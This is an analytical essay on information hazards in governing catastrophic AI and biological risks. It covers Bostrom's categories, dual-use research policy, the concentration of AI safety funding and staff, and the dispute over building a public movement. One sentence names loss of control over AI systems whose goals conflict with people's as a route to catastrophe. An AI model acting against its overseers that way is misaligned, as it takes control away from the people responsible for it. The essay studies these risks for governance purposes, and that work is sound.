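# Small expert groups and information hazards in governing catastrophic technological risks

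## Strategy work, dual-use knowledge and information hazards

An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) gave the term its standard definition, and people now use it mostly about technologies that could cause a catastrophe, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology. Preventing such a catastrophe requires studying how it might happen, and some of the findings would also help someone cause it. A small number of researchers, officials and company staff, most of whom know one another, do much of this work and keep part of it from the public. This secrecy may protect everyone, but it may also leave mistakes uncorrected, and it lets a few people make decisions that affect a great many.

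### Catastrophic risk and strategy work

A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology will do harm so severe that whole societies could not readily recover, whether through accident, deliberate misuse or rivalry among its builders. No agreed number of deaths marks the threshold. Bostrom writes that historians believe the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed more than 50 million people, and that an all-out nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet Union could have killed more than a billion civilians. The most extreme catastrophic risks are existential risks, which threaten to extinguish intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

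*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four routes to AI catastrophe. People might lose control of systems whose goals conflict with their own. Malicious or careless users might cause a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons. Great powers might go to war over AI, or an authoritarian regime might use it to make its rule permanent. The number of deaths alone is a poor threshold for catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny could be catastrophic while killing comparatively few people.

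Strategy work is the research and planning used to decide which catastrophic risks matter most, who can reduce them and in what order to act. It is distinct from building the technology or its safeguards. Writing for Convergence Analysis on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research, which settles what goal is worth having, and tactics research, which works out how to carry out one part of a plan. For example, dividing money and people among existential risks according to how large and how near each one is counts as strategy. Finding ways to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI counts as tactics. They acknowledge that the boundary is gradual. Strategy also relies on fact-finding, since nobody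 can divide a budget by size of risk without estimates of the risks. According to Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research*, the result should be a set of specific interventions, coordinated and put in sequence.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, have catalogued about 400 questions of this sort for AI. One is how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium on dangerous AI. Training the leading systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a government that could track the chips would have some control over the training. The question rests on the premise that a moratorium might be desirable, which the institute accepts but many others do not. A comparable question in biology is which safeguards against AI-assisted creation of biological threats to develop first. Dettman, Lathrop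 and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, sorted policy and technical measures into a framework and prioritised seven.

Answering either question requires a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. A control that stops a criminal gang may not stop a government that signs a moratorium and then trains AI in a hidden data centre, because the government has resources the gang lacks, such as money, engineers and perhaps its own chip factories. Barnett and Scher therefore also ask how long actors with different starting capabilities would need to make AI chips domestically or build a data centre.

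A good threat model helps defenders decide where to spend, but an attacker who read it could use it to decide where to strike. Another question in the same catalogue is which methods countries might use to sabotage each other's AI projects, and how effective those methods are. A thorough answer would help saboteurs about as much as defenders. Rozendal and colleagues accept that strategy research can do harm this way, by uncovering new routes to catastrophe and inspiring malicious or careless people to try them. They still think it is less likely than action to cause harm directly, because its recommendations are general and leave more stages at which someone can catch a mistake. That argument is fair for mistakes but weaker for leaks, because sometimes the general idea is itself dangerous.

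### Dual-use knowledge and the norm of openness

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both protective and harmful purposes. Knowing why a cheap lock fails, for example, helps both a locksmith who wants to fit a better one and a burglar who wants to break in. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applied the term "dual use research" to legitimate research whose results people can use "for benevolent or harmful purposes". Read literally, this definition covers nearly all research. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, make the same observation about information in general and conclude that it is more useful to single out the most worrying part. This requires asking how much harm a finding could do, how many further steps someone would need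 to take to cause that harm, and who could take them.

Scientists start from the presumption that findings should be public. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described this as one of four rules that scientists feel bound by. A discovery belongs to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Merton called the rule "communism", in the sense of common ownership, and called secrecy its antithesis. Scientists follow it partly because they believe sharing is right and partly because they can earn recognition only for what they publish. Merton's example of a scientist who broke the rule is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Other people admired Cavendish's talent, but Merton quotes with approval Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social", even though Cavendish stood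 to gain nothing by his silence.

Merton was describing an ideal, and *Mertonian norms*, from The Embassy of Good Science, points out that actual research falls short of it. Publishers put discoveries behind paywalls, researchers leave results unpublished, and sociologists list secrecy among the "counter-norms" of scientific life. Under the ideal, though, scientists still need a special reason to withhold their work but not to publish it. Merton wrote the essay before the atomic bomb, and later added a footnote saying that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work. Governments have kept this presumption of openness even while adding restrictions. The US Government affirmed free and open communication of research as a continuing goal in the same 2024 policy that set out which experiments needed extra oversight.

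Outside science, too, people generally favour knowledge but readily accept many exceptions. Bostrom mentions the impartiality of juries, the anonymity of patients and voters, and trials in which patients must not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk created by the "dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information, where the information could either do harm itself or help someone to do it.

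The word "risk" means that an information hazard can exist even if no harm ever happens. A guide by Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm, the guide recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", so that the label does not end up applying to all of biology. "Potential dissemination" covers unpublished information, such as a file that a thief might copy. The harm may fall on anyone, and a person who learns how to build a weapon is seldom its victim. Knowledge that hurts the person who has it, such as a film spoiler, is only a small and mostly trivial part of the field, although some readers think the term refers only to this kind.

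Bostrom excludes two kinds of harm from the concept of an information hazard. One is harm done through a command, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. The other is harm that someone is right to inflict, as when a tip leads the police to a criminal. The tip is still a hazard from the criminal's point of view. The concept is therefore always relative to somebody's interests, and a claim that some fact is "an information hazard" is incomplete until it is clear who would be harmed.

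### How information carries the risk

Bostrom sorts hazards both by the way the information travels and by the kind of harm that follows. There are six modes of travel. Four of them matter most for dangerous technologies, and stage magic supplies a harmless illustration of each. (The other two are the influence of a bad example on those who imitate it, and a way of telling, such as a vivid description, that stirs up harmful states of mind.)

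Suppose a conjuror makes an assistant vanish from a cabinet and reappear at the back of the theatre. The trick depends on twins.

- **Data hazard:** someone passes round the workshop drawings of the cabinet. The risk comes from specific details that another person could build from.
- **Idea hazard:** someone remarks that there are two of her. The remark contains no measurements, but a rival conjuror can work out the rest.
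- **Attention hazard:** someone whispers "look at the trapdoor", which has been in plain view all evening. The audience receives no new fact, only a reason to look at one part of the stage.
- **Signalling hazard:** the whisperer's neighbours conclude that he is a bore. The risk comes from what an act of communication reveals about the sender.

A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, while the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard. Detailed data are most useful to someone who can follow instructions but could not have written them, whereas an idea is most useful to a skilled group that could work out the details but had not thought of trying. Without a threat model, it is therefore hard to say which is worse to release.

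Bostrom reasons that attention hazards arise because there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary must find out which of them work. In an invented example, suppose there are 200 possible methods, of which four would succeed, and an attacker can identify those four only by investigating methods one at a time in random order. The attacker would need about 40 attempts on average to find the first one that works, or (200 + 1) / (4 + 1). If a well-meaning public report listed the ten most worrying methods and all four were among them, an attacker working from the list would need about two attempts, or (10 + 1) / (4 + 1), even though every method on it was already public. The better defenders are at identifying their weak points, the more a published list helps attackers. Evidence is needed to show whether real attackers search this way.

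Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable, and banning a book can increase its sales, as the British government found in the 1980s when it tried to suppress *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. Bostrom classes this as an attention hazard. Signalling hazards, by contrast, concern what sharing information suggests about the sender's own qualities. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts cranks. Serious academics may avoid it for fear of looking like cranks themselves, or may use needless formalism to show that they are not. Those who work on it risk undeserved damage to their reputations, and society may lose the research.

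### Neighbouring categories

The term "information hazard" covers only true information, so a forged report that a safe medicine is poisonous does not count, even though it may kill people. Others can counter the forged report by publishing the truth, but they cannot do this when the dangerous information is itself true.

A state secret is information that a government has decided to restrict. Many state secrets are also information hazards from that government's point of view, of the kind Bostrom calls enemy hazards, in which an opponent grows stronger by learning something. But information can be hazardous without being secret, as with the publicly available genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens. Officials can also classify a document that would harm nobody. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders power and standing, and so a motive for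 secrecy apart from any danger.

Trade secrets and embarrassing facts are harder to exclude from the category of information hazards, because Bostrom's catalogue includes both. A firm suffers from an "intellectual property hazard" when a competitor obtains its recipe, and from an "embarrassment hazard" when the press obtains its accident record. A company that calls either one an information hazard is using the term correctly, but this doesn't show that disclosure would endanger the public. These cases differ from a weapon design in who would bear the harm and how much of it there would be. Embarrassment can still harm the public, however. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate.

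For more than a decade, "dual-use research of concern" was the US government's official category for life-science research with dangerous potential uses. Under the 2012 policy, which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* summarises, the research had to be reasonably expected to yield something that a person could directly misapply, with a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Federal oversight covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The 2024 policy widened that scope. The category is narrower than Bostrom's "information hazard" because it requires a serious threat and covers only the life sciences, but it is broader in including products and technologies as well as information. Atanda and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tried to combine the two in the term "information hazard of concern".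 Their term uses the threshold of the 2024 category but applies only to information, and it is meant to cover subjects beyond the official lists, such as the use of AI in biology.

In July 2026 the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers now judge research by its risk instead of by a list of agents. Consequences well short of catastrophe could qualify, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy includes "information hazard" among the possible consequences but does not define it. The ban mostly does not cover purely computational research, so such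 work may produce an information hazard in Bostrom's sense and still be eligible for federal funding.

### Three cases at the boundary

A published fact can still be an information hazard. Reprinting a pathogen's genome from a public database adds little data hazard, since anyone who wanted the sequence could already download it. But picking that genome out of thousands and explaining why it is worrying may create an attention hazard. Similarly, connecting two forgotten papers may add far more risk than repeating textbook material, which adds almost none. Prior publication is therefore a reason to expect a smaller risk, but how much smaller depends on how obscure the fact was and who would otherwise have noticed it.

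A true report that some weapon is possible is an idea hazard even if it includes no method. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating an atomic bomb provided valuable information, because it made others more likely to succeed in building one. A group that knows the goal is reachable can justify years of expense that it would not have risked on a guess. Strictly, only true information counts as an information hazard, but when researchers first suspect that a weapon is feasible, they often cannot tell whether they are right. A mistaken report could start the same arms programme as a correct one, so in practice the person deciding whether to publish has to treat both alike, based on the evidence available at the time.

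The third case is a company that withholds a result useful to both its rivals and attackers, such as a cheaper way to train a powerful AI system. Rivals could use the result to catch up, which would harm the company competitively. A wide range of people could also use it to build systems they then misuse or fail to control. Bostrom classifies this as a "development hazard", the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the current competitors are. An outsider who knows only that the company is withholding the result cannot tell which harm it is trying to prevent, but the company's other conduct offers some clues. If its motive were safety, one would expect it to share the result in confidence with people who could build defences, and to keep withholding it from the public even after its rivals had found it themselves. Official rules do not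 always separate the two motives either. In its 2026 policy, the US Government tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and the same sentence extends that protection to confidential business information.

A result's place in Bostrom's catalogue does not by itself justify hiding it. Bostrom lists harms but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Bostrom suggests that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, since societies may invest too little in knowledge even after counting its dangers. Restrictions on information have also often served special interests. Perhaps the strongest argument for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard on Bostrom's account. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and people who see others making convenient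 exceptions may stop following them.

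## Why the work is concentrated in a small set of actors

Few people make these judgements about hazardous information, because few do the work that produces it. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. Only some of the 500 do strategy work. The count is rough because it omits academics and Chinese institutes that do similar research under other names, and includes staff at broader institutes who spend little of their time on catastrophic risk. The AI companies also employ few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

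In biosecurity, fewer than 100 people work full-time on preventing the worst catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. This figure includes only people who start from the worst case and plan backwards from it. Many epidemiologists and vaccine researchers also do work that would help in an engineered pandemic, which makes the field hard to define. For example, *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) collects news from 16 organisations in the field, including CEPI, an international partnership that speeds up vaccine development.

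Money comes from even fewer sources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
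| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and would supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Both shares are approximate because some grants appear in two rows and the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The funding is less diverse than the falling share suggests. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, provided the other $34 million. The OpenAI Foundation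 owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies whose products the field is trying to make safe. Roughly 30 to 60 people worldwide choose which AI safety projects get grants.

Biosecurity gets much less than AI safety from the same donors. By March 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund had given a little over $260 million in total, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's page. That is less than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts biology's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants at 7 per cent, or about $2.4 million, compared with 86 per cent for AI.

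Five claims support limiting the work to a small set of actors: few actors can change the outcome, the necessary expertise is scarce, a conversation with a decision-maker achieves more than one with the public, mass attention politicises an issue or starts a race, and some of the content is hazardous. People often treat these as a single claim, but each could be false while the others were true.

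### Few actors can change the outcome

*Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) argues that a handful of institutions create most of the danger. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of nuclear weapons, and a US president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. Leading AI models need so much electricity and computing power that very few companies can build them. FJehn names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Google also belongs on the list.

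The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could therefore slow AI development by controlling exports from a few companies. Biology has a looser equivalent in the companies that make DNA to order. They can check an order and the customer before shipping, but they far outnumber the makers of leading chips.

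In a model of biological attacks by Sandberg and Nelson (2020), which FJehn summarises, an attacker must conceive a plan, carry it out and test it, evade capture, and scale up. Each step is easier with more resources, so large institutions may matter more than the far greater number of hostile individuals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 hostile individuals each have a 5 per cent chance of getting through each of four steps, and 10 hostile organisations each have a 60 per cent chance. The expected number that complete all four is 10,000 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.06, for individuals and 10 × 0.6⁴, or about 1.3, for organisations, which is about twenty times higher.

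The result depends heavily on technology. If new tools doubled the individuals' chance of success at each step to 10 per cent, the expected number who finish would rise sixteenfold, to 1.0, and the two groups would be almost equally dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that their conclusion could change in this way. The claim that a few actors control the outcome therefore applies to present technology and may not remain true.

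Many people can still influence this small set of actors. Presidents face elections, and companies need customers, staff, investors and planning permission. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes an example from animal welfare. Henry Spira, an early campaigner with little money, threatened the reputations of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while meeting their employees regularly, and kept up both until the companies changed their practices. Spira's campaigns are famous because they worked, and the changes presumably cost those companies far less than halting a leading model would cost an AI developer. Still, the campaigns suggest that public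 pressure can make private persuasion more effective.

### The expertise is scarce

Someone planning how to govern AI needs to understand the technology, the relevant government and the past several years of debate. Few people understand all three, and an amateur can do damage, for instance by campaigning for a rule that the technology has already made obsolete.

The field has plenty of beginners but lacks experienced people who can supervise them, run organisations or deal with politicians. Many of the fellowships that train newcomers accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and some accepted fewer people than they had room for. Even so, the fellowships together were on course to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the whole field in 2025.

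Part of that shortage comes from how the field chooses people. Organisations often want senior staff who already know the community and share its aims, and few experienced outsiders qualify. People without a research background tend to find their first job through personal contacts. Funders reinforce the pattern by offering few open applications. Of the five funders with the largest expected budgets for 2026, only Coefficient Giving had open calls for proposals on 1 November, according to Manifund. Longview had none open, Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

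Some of this concentration has an innocent explanation. Campos and Schiff note that donors began funding the field before universities offered courses or credentials in it, so donors had to rely on their own judgement of people. A few dozen grantmakers also cannot read thousands of applications carefully. Entry is getting easier for junior people. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 small grants, nearly all of them in 2026. But candidates will be scarce in a field that selects for shared assumptions, because few people hold them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports what 17 experts said when asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Being too insular was one of the most common themes, although their answers varied widely. Scarcity explains why the work started small, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it small once money and applicants are available.

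### Decision-makers or the public

The case for private persuasion is that some listeners have far more power than others. FJehn repeats an example from Nathan and Hyams (2022), who interviewed 16 people in government, civil society and business about global risks. One interviewee valued talking to people who might end up advising a sovereign wealth fund, because a slight change in how an adviser framed the world could redirect tens of billions of dollars.

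The field's donors acted on this view for about a decade. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and created a supply of trained people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. The effort had some success. In 2023 the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

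It is much harder to say whether the strategy reduced the risk. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both positions depend on an untestable guess about what would have happened without the grant.

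Access also has drawbacks. Campos and Schiff warn that close social ties with AI companies may discourage the field from funding anything too hostile to the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are "too cozy" with them. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

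Private persuasion works best on issues to which the public pays little attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on such issues. Relying on these conditions is a further weakness, because they suit industry lobbyists at least as well as small groups of experts, and the lobbyists have more money.

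### Attention and politics

Many in the field have feared that publicity would encourage the projects it warned about. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, according to Transformer. Another fear is that publicity would turn a technical question into a contest between political camps. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into opposing sides has already polarised the field, leaving policymakers either to support AI safety or to push back against it.

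Another worry is that public warnings could provoke violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly written about existential risk from AI and posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case cannot show that public warnings make violence more likely. Transformer gives the climate movement as a counterexample, because it told the public for decades that the stakes were existential without provoking the violence against oil executives that one might have expected.

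Experts do not keep an issue out of politics by staying quiet, however, because others are free to speak. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to promote the industry's interests and claims a total of $140 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If McCoy is right, a small expert group that avoids politics gives up its influence without making the issue any less political.

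### The dispute over a mass movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay by the AI policy writer Leicht, makes the fullest argument against organising the public. Leicht observes that movements hold together around specific demands. Useful demands about AI keep changing because the technology does. A movement formed to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be campaigning for something unworkable, and its members might treat any change of demand as betrayal.

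Leicht adds that a safety movement would have no visible measure of whether it was reducing the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could see whether deaths were falling, which allowed them to move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects that, without such a measure, the movement would be taken over by more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies or concern for the environment.

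The essay's other main argument is that donor-funded protests could damage the credibility of both protesters and experts. Politicians respond to a small protest when they think it reveals a wider mood among voters. If they learn that wealthy donors paid to organise it, they may discount both the protest and public concern that would have existed anyway. The protesters' worst behaviour would also hurt the experts' reputation. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if people can tell the two apart, and in AI safety they often share funders. Leicht prefers organisations that speak for a particular group, such as young people, artists or workers.

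Others in the field have turned to the public. For decades, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated persuading the public as a distraction. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, have since published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. The protest drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

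ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays popular video-makers. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew a total of just over 8,000. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects that make content about AI safety. But views are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

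Supporters of a broad movement mostly want to start from what people already worry about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages they had written about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

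The test ranked messages against each other, so some theme had to come last, and the result doesn't show that messages about existential risk fail outright. The test also didn't measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a representative. The researchers' focus groups give some reason to doubt that people would, because participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own prospects with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that promotes this kind of outreach.

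Leicht and the movement's supporters might both accept these results and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about whether policies that answer everyday complaints would also make a catastrophe less likely. For Leicht, the results confirm that a popular movement would have to be about something other than catastrophe, and would end up seeking something other than protection from it. McCoy sees jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a single problem, a few unaccountable executives gathering enormous power, which people worried about extinction are also trying to prevent. Transformer adds that campaigners on existential risk have little to lose from joining a coalition, since the public already ranks the issue last.

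A coalition would also have to be built first. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, towns protesting against data centres and researchers writing about superintelligence.

### Polls and ballots in 2026

Leicht's own best example shows voters influencing policy. In 2025 Congress considered stopping US states from passing their own AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove the proposal. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn and worked because senators thought it was genuine. Leicht therefore objects to manufacturing public support, not to relying on it.

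Polls from autumn 2026 suggest there is broad public concern about AI to rely on. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, hold that view, while 8 per cent think development is too slow. So far, ordinary voters have not divided along party lines in the way the argument about politicisation predicts. In a September Quinnipiac poll, discussed in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026), 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

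That last figure is compatible with the finding that existential risk comes last in rankings, because a person can be concerned about a danger when asked and still care more about work or children. Politicians probably respond more to the ranking, since they lose nothing by ignoring a worry that voters never act on.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

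These votes seem to contradict the claim that the public has no leverage. AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, and a town can refuse to host one without first persuading an executive or a senator. But the opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and did not ask for safety tests or limits on dangerous abilities. A company that one town turns away can also try another town or another country. The votes could therefore have almost no effect on catastrophic risk, or even increase it if building moves to places with weaker oversight. To that extent, they support Leicht's prediction that more popular causes would crowd out safety.

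They may still matter to people worried about catastrophe because they suggest what an alliance could do. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that experts have been wasting the chance by correcting the public's complaints about data centres, since even accurate corrections sound like being told what to think. A better test will be whether a coalition that formed over electricity bills would support a measure aimed at catastrophic risk, such as compulsory testing of the most capable models.

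### Why biology may be different

The remaining argument for a small group is that some of the content is hazardous. On its own, this is a reason to restrict particular documents, but most of the discussion can still be open. For example, the public doesn't need to see the list of sequences that would raise an alarm to debate whether companies that make DNA must check their orders.

The argument is stronger in biology than in AI because knowledge is more often what an attacker lacks. Someone who learned how to train a leading AI model would still need the chips, electricity and money. Biological equipment is cheaper and more widespread, so a careless publication could raise a hostile individual's chance of success at several steps at once. In an April 2026 call for biosecurity projects, Coefficient Giving warns that AI could itself lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons.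 In the example above, this kind of change made individuals sixteen times more dangerous.

Biosecurity also depends less on public pressure. Many biosecurity measures threaten nobody's main business, whereas limits on AI would restrict the main business of some very rich companies, and experts may need voters' support to overcome the companies' opposition. Staying quiet is also more realistic in biology, because few people have ever thought about who checks DNA orders, while most already use AI or hear about it and have opinions about it.

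The case for secrecy is weaker if the attackers it is meant to stop are very rare. FJehn reports that Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) searched for groups with both the will and the ability to destroy humanity and found none. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, may not have wanted human extinction. Members told the researcher Mark Juergensmeyer that they expected to survive an apocalypse and rebuild the world. A group could still cause a catastrophe without wanting extinction. But if well-resourced institutions are the greater danger for now, as Sandberg and Nelson's model implies, keeping the public uninformed removes one check on them.

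Much biosecurity work is not hazardous. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, set out a four-part plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. One part is to make indoor air safer using technology that is already widely available, and another is to detect new diseases early. An attacker would learn little from a public campaign for better ventilation, and few landlords or school boards are likely to pay for the improvements without one.

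## Whether talking about a danger makes it worse

Some specialists worry about attention hazards, the risks of drawing attention to something already public. Even a campaign for better ventilation may remind people that someone could release a disease on purpose, which these specialists would rather leave unsaid. The worry makes sense in theory, but the historical evidence comes from a few episodes that writers often retell with more confidence than the records justify.

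### How a warning can shorten a search

A simpler version of the earlier example, in which an attacker works from a published list, counts the years saved instead of the attempts. Suppose that only one of 20 possible routes to a weapon works and each takes a year to test. An unaided search takes an average of (20 + 1) / 2, or 10.5 years. A public list of four routes that includes the working one cuts the average to (4 + 1) / 2, or 2.5 years, a saving of eight years.

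How much time the list saves an attacker depends on how good it is. If there is an even chance that it includes the working route, an attacker who tries the listed routes first and then the other 16 needs 7.5 years on average. If the experts chose no better than chance, the list saves no time. A list of fashionable fears that left out the working route would slow the attacker down.

Attackers who can run only a few tests gain the most from a good list. A group limited to five tests has a 25 per cent chance of finding the route unaided, but is certain to find it with the list. A state that could run all 20 tests at once would find it within a year with or without the list. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered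 hazards widely, because those adversaries probably know them already. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, most of them may never reach even an easy insight on their own.

The effect of publishing also depends on what the attacker would have learned anyway. Suppose another organisation would have published the same four routes two years later. An attacker who tested at random for those two years and then switched to the list would need about 4.1 years on average, so publishing now saves the attacker about 1.6 years rather than eight. Those 1.6 years are the counterfactual effect of the disclosure, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

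The model assumes the attacker is already searching, so it leaves out the possibility that a warning could persuade someone to start. It also ends when the attacker finds the route, although most of the difficulty in real weapons programmes came after that point.

### Al-Zawahiri's message

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract terrorists is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They held a message from al-Zawahiri to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, about biological and chemical weapons. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how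 easily people could make them. The two men started a programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces much of the message.

Al-Zawahiri's message to Atif is better evidence than most claims about terrorists' motives, because he was writing privately to a colleague and helped to run the programme himself. But he also wanted Atif to support the project, and saying that the enemy feared these weapons was a good way to persuade him. He may therefore have given the warnings more credit than they deserved.

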